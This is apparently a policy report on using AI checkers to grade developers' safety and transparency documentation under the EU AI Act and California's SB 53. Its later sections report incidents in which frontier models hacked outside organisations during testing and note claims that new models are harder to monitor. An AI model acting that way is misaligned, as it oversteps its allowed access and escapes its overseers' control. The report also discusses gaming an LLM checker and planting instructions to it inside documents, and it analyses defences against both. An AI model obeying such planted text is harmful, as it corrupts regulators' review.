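For the MÖVE matrix, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 disagreed with the human scores in 27.4% of cases, or about 224 of the 819 answers. A team member reviewed those cases and corrected the scores where necessary. This rate doesn't show whether the agent or the people were right more often. Because the agent's disagreements determined which scores were reviewed, the final labels partly reflect its judgement. Any mistake that the agent and the people shared would not have been reviewed, so the labels could overstate the accuracy of a checker built on a similar model.

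Wan and colleagues used an agent built on Claude 4 to look for evidence on the six companies that had not submitted reports: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI. People separately searched the same kinds of sources. On average, the agent found information that the people had missed on 13 indicators per company, and missed information that they had found on 8 per company.

The agent did worse on the subjects that matter most for Annex XI. On training data, computing resources and other inputs, it missed up to 8 indicators per company and added at most 1. It did better on subjects such as usage policies and monitoring after release, where it added 3 to 14. Wan and colleagues think this is because information about training is usually deep in a few long documents, while information on the other subjects is scattered over many pages. The agent also returned material that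 only looked relevant, so the team reviewed everything it found, and some of those judgements required expertise.

Even human graders initially found apparent gaps that later closed. After companies saw their first scores, they clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures for 18.9 indicators on average, and their scores rose by 9.71 points. The increase may reflect both new disclosures and information that the graders had overlooked or misread.

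### Facts that developers leave out

The MÖVE matrix gives the most direct view of the Form's entries. These are the gaps that Dalerci and colleagues report, converted from percentages to numbers of models:

| Question from the Form | Models with no public information |
| --- | --- |
| Kinds of AI system that the model can or should not go into | 38 of 39 |
| Energy used for training | 33 of 39 |
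| How the developer measured or estimated that energy | 31 of 39 |
| Measures against unsuitable training data | 20 of 39 |
| Measures against bias in the data | 15 of 39 |

The most common gap is probably the least serious. A developer could close it by listing a few examples, such as conversational assistants and decision-support tools, but most developers prefer to market their models as suitable for almost anything. Outsiders would have more trouble replacing the missing energy figures.

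The models averaged 97% on architecture and size, 48.4% on training and data, and 11.5% on computing and energy. The scale separates partial answers from absent ones, but the published averages mostly combine them. For example, only 7 of the 39 models had full documentation of how developers obtained and selected their data, and documentation for the other 32 was partial or missing.

Wan and colleagues found the same weak spots among larger companies. Only IBM and the enterprise AI company Writer disclosed the computation and energy used for the final training run. Ten of the 13 companies, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, gave none of the main facts about environmental impact. Eight companies scored nothing on any of five indicators about the training data, such as its size and mix of languages.

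The two reviews differ sharply on the disclosure of basic facts about the model. MÖVE's figure is 97%, while Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored zero on every indicator in the index's section on model information. Part of the difference comes from the sample, since MÖVE includes many open models, whose developers can hardly hide the architecture or number of parameters. The questions also differ. The index gives a single point for disclosing the inputs, outputs, size, components and architecture together, so a company that withholds only the size gets no point. MÖVE has separate questions for architecture and size, and gives partial credit.

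Section 2 of Annex XI and SB 53's transparency report both cover risk evaluations, which were less common than capability evaluations. Twelve of the 13 companies published capability results, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) evaluated risks before release and published the results at release. Five named the outside parties they had contracted to evaluate risks, and three published evidence that their mitigations worked. These figures predate SB 53's reporting duties.

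The index scores each indicator yes or no. A zero can mean that the company published nothing or that what it published was too vague, so the scores don't measure how common vagueness is. Wan and colleagues tightened several indicators for this edition because companies had earned points for empty answers, such as describing a language model as capable of "text generation".

### Missing and vague answers in safety frameworks

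Stelling and colleagues separate the two much better. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention, 10% if it barely acknowledges the criterion, 25% if it gives sparse detail, and 50% if it gives decent information with important gaps. Wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than a firm commitment.

Counting the individual scores for all 780 pairs of company and criterion gives the following totals:

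- 331 (42%) at 0%
- 292 (37%) at 10% or 25%
- 157 (20%) at 50% or more

The middle group corresponds only roughly to "vague", because a strict reader might count some answers scored at 10% as missing, and some answers scored at 50% would still be vague under SB 53.

How often information is missing rather than vague depends heavily on the subject. The next table gives company counts for the criteria closest to SB 53's elements. The match is loose, so a company can fail a criterion without failing the element listed beside it.

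| Related SB 53 element | Criterion | 0% | 10–25% | 50% or more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2. Thresholds | Capability thresholds described in words | 0 | 9 | 3 |
| 2. Thresholds | Capability thresholds with numbers | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| 3. Mitigations | Safeguards against misuse defined for every threshold | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| 4. Review before deployment | A procedure for deciding whether to go ahead | 0 | 2 | 10 |
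| 5. Third parties | Outsiders repeat the capability tests | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| 5. Third parties | Outsiders verify the safeguards against misuse | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| 7. Security | Security measures defined for every threshold | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 8. Incidents | Procedures for escalating incidents | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 9. Internal governance | Internal audit involved in AI governance | 7 | 4 | 1 |

Companies rarely omit thresholds and mitigations, but they often describe them in little detail. Many thresholds refer to "meaningful uplift", for example, without specifying how much help to an attacker counts as meaningful. Independent oversight is more often missing altogether. Nine of the twelve frameworks don't mention a management-level risk committee, and eight don't mention an executive risk officer.

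A checker would therefore nearly always find relevant text on thresholds and mitigations and have to judge how detailed it is, but on outside verification and audit it would more often have to confirm that there is none. Procedures for deciding on deployment are the documents' clearest strength, so a checker that flagged most of them would probably be too harsh. None of the 65 criteria closely matches SB 53's items on substantially modified models and on risk from internal use, which were among the hardest to grade in OpenAI's framework.

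The number of vague answers is also a poor indicator of how good a framework is. Anthropic had 24 vague answers (those scored 10–25%) and Cohere had 23, even though Anthropic had the highest overall score (34%) and Cohere the lowest (8%). Their overall scores differed because Anthropic had 12 answers at 0% and 29 at 50% or more, while Cohere had 38 at 0% and 4 at 50% or more.

### Revisions that made commitments vaguer

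Some companies have blurred their own text. Stelling and colleagues compared successive versions of two frameworks and lowered several scores as a result:

| Company and subject | Earlier version | Later version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google DeepMind, threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | Acceleration such as "2x" compared with 2020–2024 | Acceleration compared with "historical rates" |
| Google DeepMind, governance | Names three internal councils | "Appropriate governance function" |
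| Google DeepMind, safety cases | "Will be updated" | "May be updated if deemed necessary" |
| xAI, outside testing | Commits to outside tests of its safeguards | May give vetted outsiders unredacted documents |

These pairs are useful for testing a checker because a company removed the detail, and text that a researcher makes vague may differ from what companies really write. There are too few pairs for a full test, and experts would still have to grade both versions because the earlier one may already have been vague.

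A weaker written commitment doesn't show that the company's practice changed. Stelling and colleagues point out that a revision may reflect what a company has learned, but that outsiders can't tell when the company gives no reasons. Anthropic gave extensive reasons when it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally from version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. An automated checker would find the commitment missing from the new version with or without those reasons.

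### Why the scores don't measure legal compliance

All of these reviews rely on what companies choose to show outsiders, but most of the information in Annex XI goes only to authorities that request it. For example, the developers of the 33 MÖVE models without a public energy figure could all have one on file. Dalerci and colleagues based their questions on the information that the AI Office can request, so the matrix measures how much of it developers voluntarily make public.

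Their comparison of companies that signed the Code of Practice with those that didn't illustrates the difference. Models from signatories averaged 27.6 points out of 42, and the others 26.3. But signing the Code earns two of those points, and without them signatories average 25.6, slightly behind the others. On computing and energy, signatories scored 5.6%, compared with 16.7% for the others. The Code doesn't commit signatories to publishing this information, so the gap isn't evidence that they are breaking it. The other group also contains more open models, whose developers tend to publish more.

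The developers of some of these models may not have to provide the documentation, or may not have to yet. MÖVE includes many open models, and the AI Act's open-source exemption probably covers some of them. Every model in the 2025 index was already a flagship in May 2025, so developers generally have until August 2027 to comply for any that were on the EU market at that time.

Several criteria also go further than the law. Wan and colleagues award points for disclosing water use, the total cost of building the model and an organisation chart, none of which Annex XI lists. Stelling and colleagues want companies to express the risk they will accept as a probability multiplied by a severity. All twelve companies scored zero on this criterion, which SB 53 doesn't require. The benchmark is deliberately aspirational, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such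 a young field.

In other places, the MÖVE matrix sets a lower standard than the law. It has no question on the number of data points or the type and provenance of the training data, although Annex XI requires this information. Dalerci and colleagues also chose a permissive reading for two questions, on proving a model's origin and on access methods, because a strict one would have penalised whole types of distribution. A model with a perfect score could therefore still lack required documentation.

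The frameworks SB 53 requires are public, so a review of them could come closer to a compliance check. The existing review is not a compliance check because it mostly covers voluntary policies. Stelling and colleagues graded Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy instead of its Frontier Compliance Framework, which they considered less comprehensive, and they finished before OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework. They also graded smaller companies, some of which may not meet SB 53's computing and revenue thresholds.

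Rankings also change with the choice of criteria. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index has 33 indicators in six domains and covers safety research and model cards as well as frameworks. Stelling and colleagues report that Google DeepMind ranks above Meta in the index, while their own scores put Meta slightly ahead, 21% to 20%. They attribute the difference to Meta's more explicit commitments on modelling risks and on monitoring models after release. Neither ranking shows which company better meets its legal duties.

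### Turning the reviews into reference labels

The labels from Stelling and colleagues would be the easiest to reuse for SB 53. Each of the 780 scores comes with quotations, reasons and suggestions for improvement, more than 100,000 words in total. A tester could treat items scored 0% as missing and those scored 10% or 25% as vague, and have experts regrade those scored 50% against the statute's wording. The review assesses whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is good, which limits its value as a safety rating but suits a documentation check.

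Two researchers reviewed scores that a colleague had already given, so the labels don't show how often independent graders would agree. Several of the researchers also worked at SaferAI, which had helped the technology company G42 write its framework. G42 came third of the twelve. Stelling and colleagues disclose this link, but a tester could reasonably have G42's answers graded again by people with no connection to the company.

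The individual MÖVE scores are the closest match for the Form because their scale runs from no information to partial information to clear information. A tester should match questions by their full text, since some titles are misleading. The question titled "Training time (compute)" is about the number of operations, and the one on data curation uses the Form's wording on how the developer obtained and selected the data. Experts would have to write new labels for entries that the matrix leaves out, such as the number of data points.

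The transparency index offers better evidence of how well human graders agree. Two people independently scored each of 1,300 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 89.4% of them. If both awarded points at about the same rate, that is a kappa of roughly 0.75, a sensible comparison for a checker's agreement on similar yes-or-no questions. This figure doesn't apply to the harder choice between vague and adequate. To use the index for that, experts would first have to separate the zeros into companies that published nothing and companies that published too little.

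*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, a report by Stelling, Yang and colleagues published by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, matches the Code's safety and security measures with quotations from company documents. It also lists the measures for which it has fewer than three relevant quotations. A tester could start from this report, since the quotations could save experts time in finding passages to grade, and the measures with few quotations are good places to look for real omissions. The number of quotations doesn't show whether a measure is met, because one precise sentence can satisfy a requirement that five vague ones don't.

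## From verdicts to a regulator's decision

A checker only produces verdicts, and an agency such as the AI Office still has to act on them. It can close an item, have a staff member read the passage, or ask the developer a question. The right choice depends on the verdict and on the consequences of a mistake.

### Closing, reading and asking

An agency can reasonably close an item when the checker calls it adequate and a program has confirmed that the quotation the checker cites appears in the document. A person should review most other verdicts before the agency contacts the developer. The checker may have overlooked an appendix, the item may not apply to the model, or the law may require less detail than the checker's instructions do. The agency should question the developer last, because a formal request needs a legal basis and a stated purpose, and asking for information the document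 already contains makes the agency look careless.

Missing and vague answers call for different questions. The examples below are invented.

| | Missing | Vague |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the file contains | No figure for the number of data points used in testing | "We test our safeguards thoroughly before release" |
| What a reader checks first | Whether the figure is elsewhere, and whether the item applies | Which facts the text leaves open, and whether the item requires them |
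| Question to the developer | "Where do you give this figure? If you don't, why not?" | "Which safeguards did you test, against which attacks, and how often did they fail?" |
| Likely reply | A page number, another document or a reason | More detail, or an argument that the text is detailed enough |

The agency can ask about many missing items in one standard letter, and the developer can resolve some of them by giving a page number. Following up on a vague answer takes more work. If the agency asks only for "more detail", the developer can send another vague paragraph, so the question has to name the facts that the first answer didn't specify. If the checker records those facts, agency staff already have most of what they need to write the question.

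The EU AI Office can evaluate a model itself if the information it has requested is insufficient, as Christoph (2026) explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* It can therefore respond to a second vague reply with an evaluation instead of a third letter.

California has no comparable routine. ARI, a US advocacy group, argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement therefore depends on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. A journalist or watchdog who runs a checker on the public frameworks could supply some of those reports.

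### How many flags would be wrong

Suppose a developer's documents should cover 60 items but disclose only 54. A checker catches all 6 gaps but overlooks 5% of the disclosures, so it also wrongly reports 54 × 0.05 = 2.7 items as missing. Of its 8.7 flags, 2.7 are wrong, or about 31%.

In general, if the documents disclose d items and omit m, and the checker overlooks a share e of the disclosures and catches a share c of the gaps, then

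share of flags that are wrong = e·d / (e·d + c·m)

The next table keeps 60 items and assumes that the checker catches every real gap.

| Disclosures overlooked | Wrong flags, 6 items missing | Wrong flags, 2 items missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 8% | 22% |
| 5% | 31% | 59% |
| 10% | 47% | 74% |

An agency that sent every flag straight to the developer would therefore send the most thorough developers mostly mistaken questions. Having a person review the flags first makes a large difference. With 30 developers like the one in the first example, the checker would raise 261 flags, 81 of them false. At 20 minutes per flag, a person could review them all in 87 hours. If that person removed nine in ten of the false flags and kept all the real ones, developers would receive 188 questions, about 8 of them mistaken.

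### Vague text that passes

The opposite error is to call a vague answer adequate. Suppose 12 of the 54 disclosures are actually vague and a lenient checker passes half of those 12. The agency then closes six items it should have asked about, which is as many as the omissions it found.

A regulator has good reason to fear a false pass more than a false flag. A false flag usually gets corrected, because a reader finds the relevant passage or the developer points to it. Nobody has the same incentive to correct a false pass, because the developer benefits from it and the agency's staff never see the item. If the agency later wants to reopen the matter, the developer can reply that its documentation already passed review. Several of the models tested on high-risk documentation graded more leniently than lawyers and other experts.

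The balance may be different for other users. A watchdog that publicly accuses a company of omitting information that is in an appendix damages its own credibility and possibly the company's reputation. It should care more about false flags, or at least have a person check every flag before publication.

An agency can reduce false passes by making the checker stricter, but its staff would have more to read. If a stricter setting caught 11 of the 12 vague answers instead of 6, but also flagged 8 of the 42 adequate ones, staff would have 13 more items to read per developer. At 20 minutes each, that would take a little over four hours, which seems reasonable.

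Staff should also read a random sample of the items that the checker closed, because the agency can't estimate the rate of false passes without one. In the lenient example, about one closed item in eight is vague, so a sample of 40 would include about five vague items and take about 13 hours to read.

### The AI Office's first requests

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026, three weeks after the AI Office gained its enforcement powers. Each was titled "Simple request for information". Developers of models with systemic risk also received questions about their extra duties. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, infers that the AI Office expected them to have drafted their documentation by then.

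The requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026). The Commission didn't name them at first. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that the questions mostly concerned safety and copyright, and that such requests come before any formal investigation. In October, the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received binding requests, as Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) reports.

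Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* gives the fullest account of the questions. The AI Office asked developers of some of the most advanced models:

- how they prevent people, or an AI, from stealing the model
- how much access they give to outside evaluators
- what they do with safety recommendations from outside
- how they monitor use of the model after release

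Not every developer of such models received these questions, because the Commission had already been in close contact with some of them.

The copyright requests went to more than 30 companies, including developers that had not published the required summary of training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright. An unpublished summary is the clearest kind of missing item, and a checker could find it by looking at each developer's website. Before enforcement began, Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* reported that leading commercial developers had also been vague, giving only broad descriptions of their data instead of specific sources. The agency has to ask such a company for the summary first, and can question the level of detail only once the summary exists.

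The safety questions are harder to trace to a particular gap. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) summarises Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), which covers the summer's incidents in which the two companies' models hacked outside organisations. According to the summary, the AI Office sent its requests after it judged that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient. The summary doesn't specify what the documents lacked, so the problem could have been missing facts, vague ones or both.

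It is also unclear whether these were the August requests or later ones. Bot Mutiny does not date them, while Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* places them after a 9 October meeting with the AI Office's scientific advisers. But the topics the article lists (security, outside evaluation and monitoring of use) closely match those Virkkunen described in August, so both may describe the same requests.

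*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a November report that the Commission's AI Office later asked for more information, including how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the two companies had changed their risk assessments and safeguards in response. The Office also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

A checker working through Annex XI would not have produced these questions, because they arose from events rather than from a gap in the list. It could still help with the replies by matching each one to its question and identifying the parts the company left unanswered.

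Before that, a lawyer has to decide whether the company is legally required to answer. The incidents happened during testing, and a law-firm partner told Euronews that the AI Act doesn't cover development and testing. According to Bot Mutiny, a Commission official thought the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market. A "missing" verdict would not help settle that dispute.

### Staff and workload

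The AI Office had more than 140 staff shortly before enforcement began, including over 40 in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). The office as a whole has well over 100 responsibilities, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. A New York Times article cited in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) found that staffing and budget limits had hampered enforcement of the Act. The nonprofit Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030 (Christoph).

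Staff time appears scarce from these figures, but reading documents may not take up most of it. Checking 30 developers against 60 items each produces 1,800 verdicts. If a person needs an hour per item to search long documents and write a reason, one pass takes 1,800 hours, or roughly one person's working year, which forty people could manage without automation.

The case for a checker is stronger when the work repeats. If each developer's documents changed four times a year and staff reread everything each time, the reading would take four people, a tenth of the safety unit. In the hypothetical example, people would read only about a quarter of the items with the lenient checker, plus the random sample. With the stricter setting, they would read almost half. Either setting would free one to three people, which would help but wouldn't solve the AI Office's staffing problem.

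Automation also has drawbacks. The Annex XI file contains trade secrets, so the AI Office could hardly send it to an outside company's chatbot. Many of the best models also come from companies the office supervises, so it would be using a developer's model to grade that developer and its competitors. The office could avoid both problems by running a model with downloadable weights on its own computers, though it would have to test that model separately.

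It is unclear whether the AI Office already uses language models to check documentation. The Star, Euractiv and Inside IT don't describe how its staff chose their questions or what software they used. The Commission plans an automated tool for a related form, the fundamental rights impact assessment that some users of high-risk systems must complete. Uuk describes the tool as a way to provide the template, not to grade the answers. For California, ARI's list of what could prompt enforcement doesn't include routine reading of developers' documents by people or software, but officials could still use such tools internally.

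### Documents written to pass a checker

Developers can run a checker too. In the best case, a developer finds a real gap in its documentation and fills it before publishing. But a developer could also keep rewording a vague answer, or have a language model reword it, until the checker accepts it.

A developer that can try repeatedly is much more likely to get a vague answer past a checker than the checker's error rate suggests. Suppose a checker wrongly passes a vague answer one time in ten. If its mistakes are independent, a developer that tries 20 wordings has a chance of 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, of finding at least one that passes. The mistakes probably aren't independent, since a checker that catches one vague answer will often catch similar ones, so the real chance would be lower. It would still be well above one in ten, and a test on ordinary documents would not reveal that.

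Some indirect evidence suggests that this could work. Even the human graders of the Foundation Model Transparency Index have given companies points for empty answers. In AIReg-Bench, a small model from 2025 was already able to write plausible compliance documentation that was entirely invented. None of this shows that a frontier developer has deliberately written documents to deceive a checker.

Christoph warns that the EU's whole enforcement effort could produce paperwork that satisfies a legal requirement but contains no safety information anyone can act on. A checker could speed this up if the developer and the agency both automated their side of the process and nobody read the result.

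An agency has several possible defences, each with limits:

- It can publish the standard of detail but keep the checker's exact instructions and model private, and change them from time to time. Developers deserve to know the standard, so secrecy can't go much further than that.
- It can remove text that a human reader wouldn't see, and treat any instruction to the checker inside a document as a reason to investigate.
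- It can compare the document with earlier versions and with other developers' documents, which helps to reveal lost details and boilerplate.
- It can give the developer an invented case and ask what its policy would require. A policy written only to pass a checker will often not yield a clear answer.
- It can ask for the records behind the text, such as a test log or the minutes of a deployment decision.

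The request for records is probably the strongest of these, because a company can't produce a test log by rewording a paragraph. It could forge one, but that would be far more serious than writing vaguely. People need time to read records, so the agency would have to reserve such requests for a few important items and a random selection of the rest.

### Adequate answers can be false

Suppose a framework contains the sentence "Two outside laboratories test every model for biological risks before release, and we publish their reports within 30 days." That sentence specifies who acts, what they do and when, so a checker should call it adequate. The verdict is still correct if no outside laboratory has ever tested a model, because the checker compared the text with the item and had no evidence about the laboratories.

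SB 53 deals with this through its separate rule against materially false or misleading statements. The two faults can occur independently:

| | True | False |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detailed | Adequate | Adequate, but a possible breach of the false-statement rule |
| Vague | Vague | Vague, and hard to prove false |

Vague text is hard to prove false because it rules out little. "We involve outside experts where appropriate" would be true even if a company had never involved any, provided it had never judged it appropriate. If an agency gets the developer to replace that sentence with a specific one, the agency then has a claim that evidence could contradict.

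A truthful disclosure can also reveal alarming safety practices. ARI points out that SB 53 doesn't stop a company from stating that it does "essentially nothing to assess or mitigate these risks". That statement would be clear and perhaps true, and it might well count as adequate for several items on a disclosure checklist, although a court could find that it doesn't describe an approach. A high number of adequate verdicts therefore doesn't show that a developer is safe, just as it doesn't show that the developer is honest.

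A checker can find some claims that may be false by looking for contradictions. If the training compute in one document is twice the figure in another, at least one of them is wrong or they measure different things. Agreement is much weaker evidence, since a developer can repeat the same false figure everywhere. To test the claims themselves, an agency needs access to the model, the company's records or its staff. Uuk summarises an open letter to EU leaders whose signatories, including the AI researcher Stuart Russell, argue that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. The signatories want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and evaluation results.

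Even a true and detailed answer may leave out the decisions behind it. For example, a developer that accurately lists its test results doesn't currently have to say whether it stopped testing because it had found the model's limits or because the release date had arrived. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that developers decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, but don't have to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without prescribing them. The taxonomy could give a checker new items to look for, though the developer would still supply the answers.
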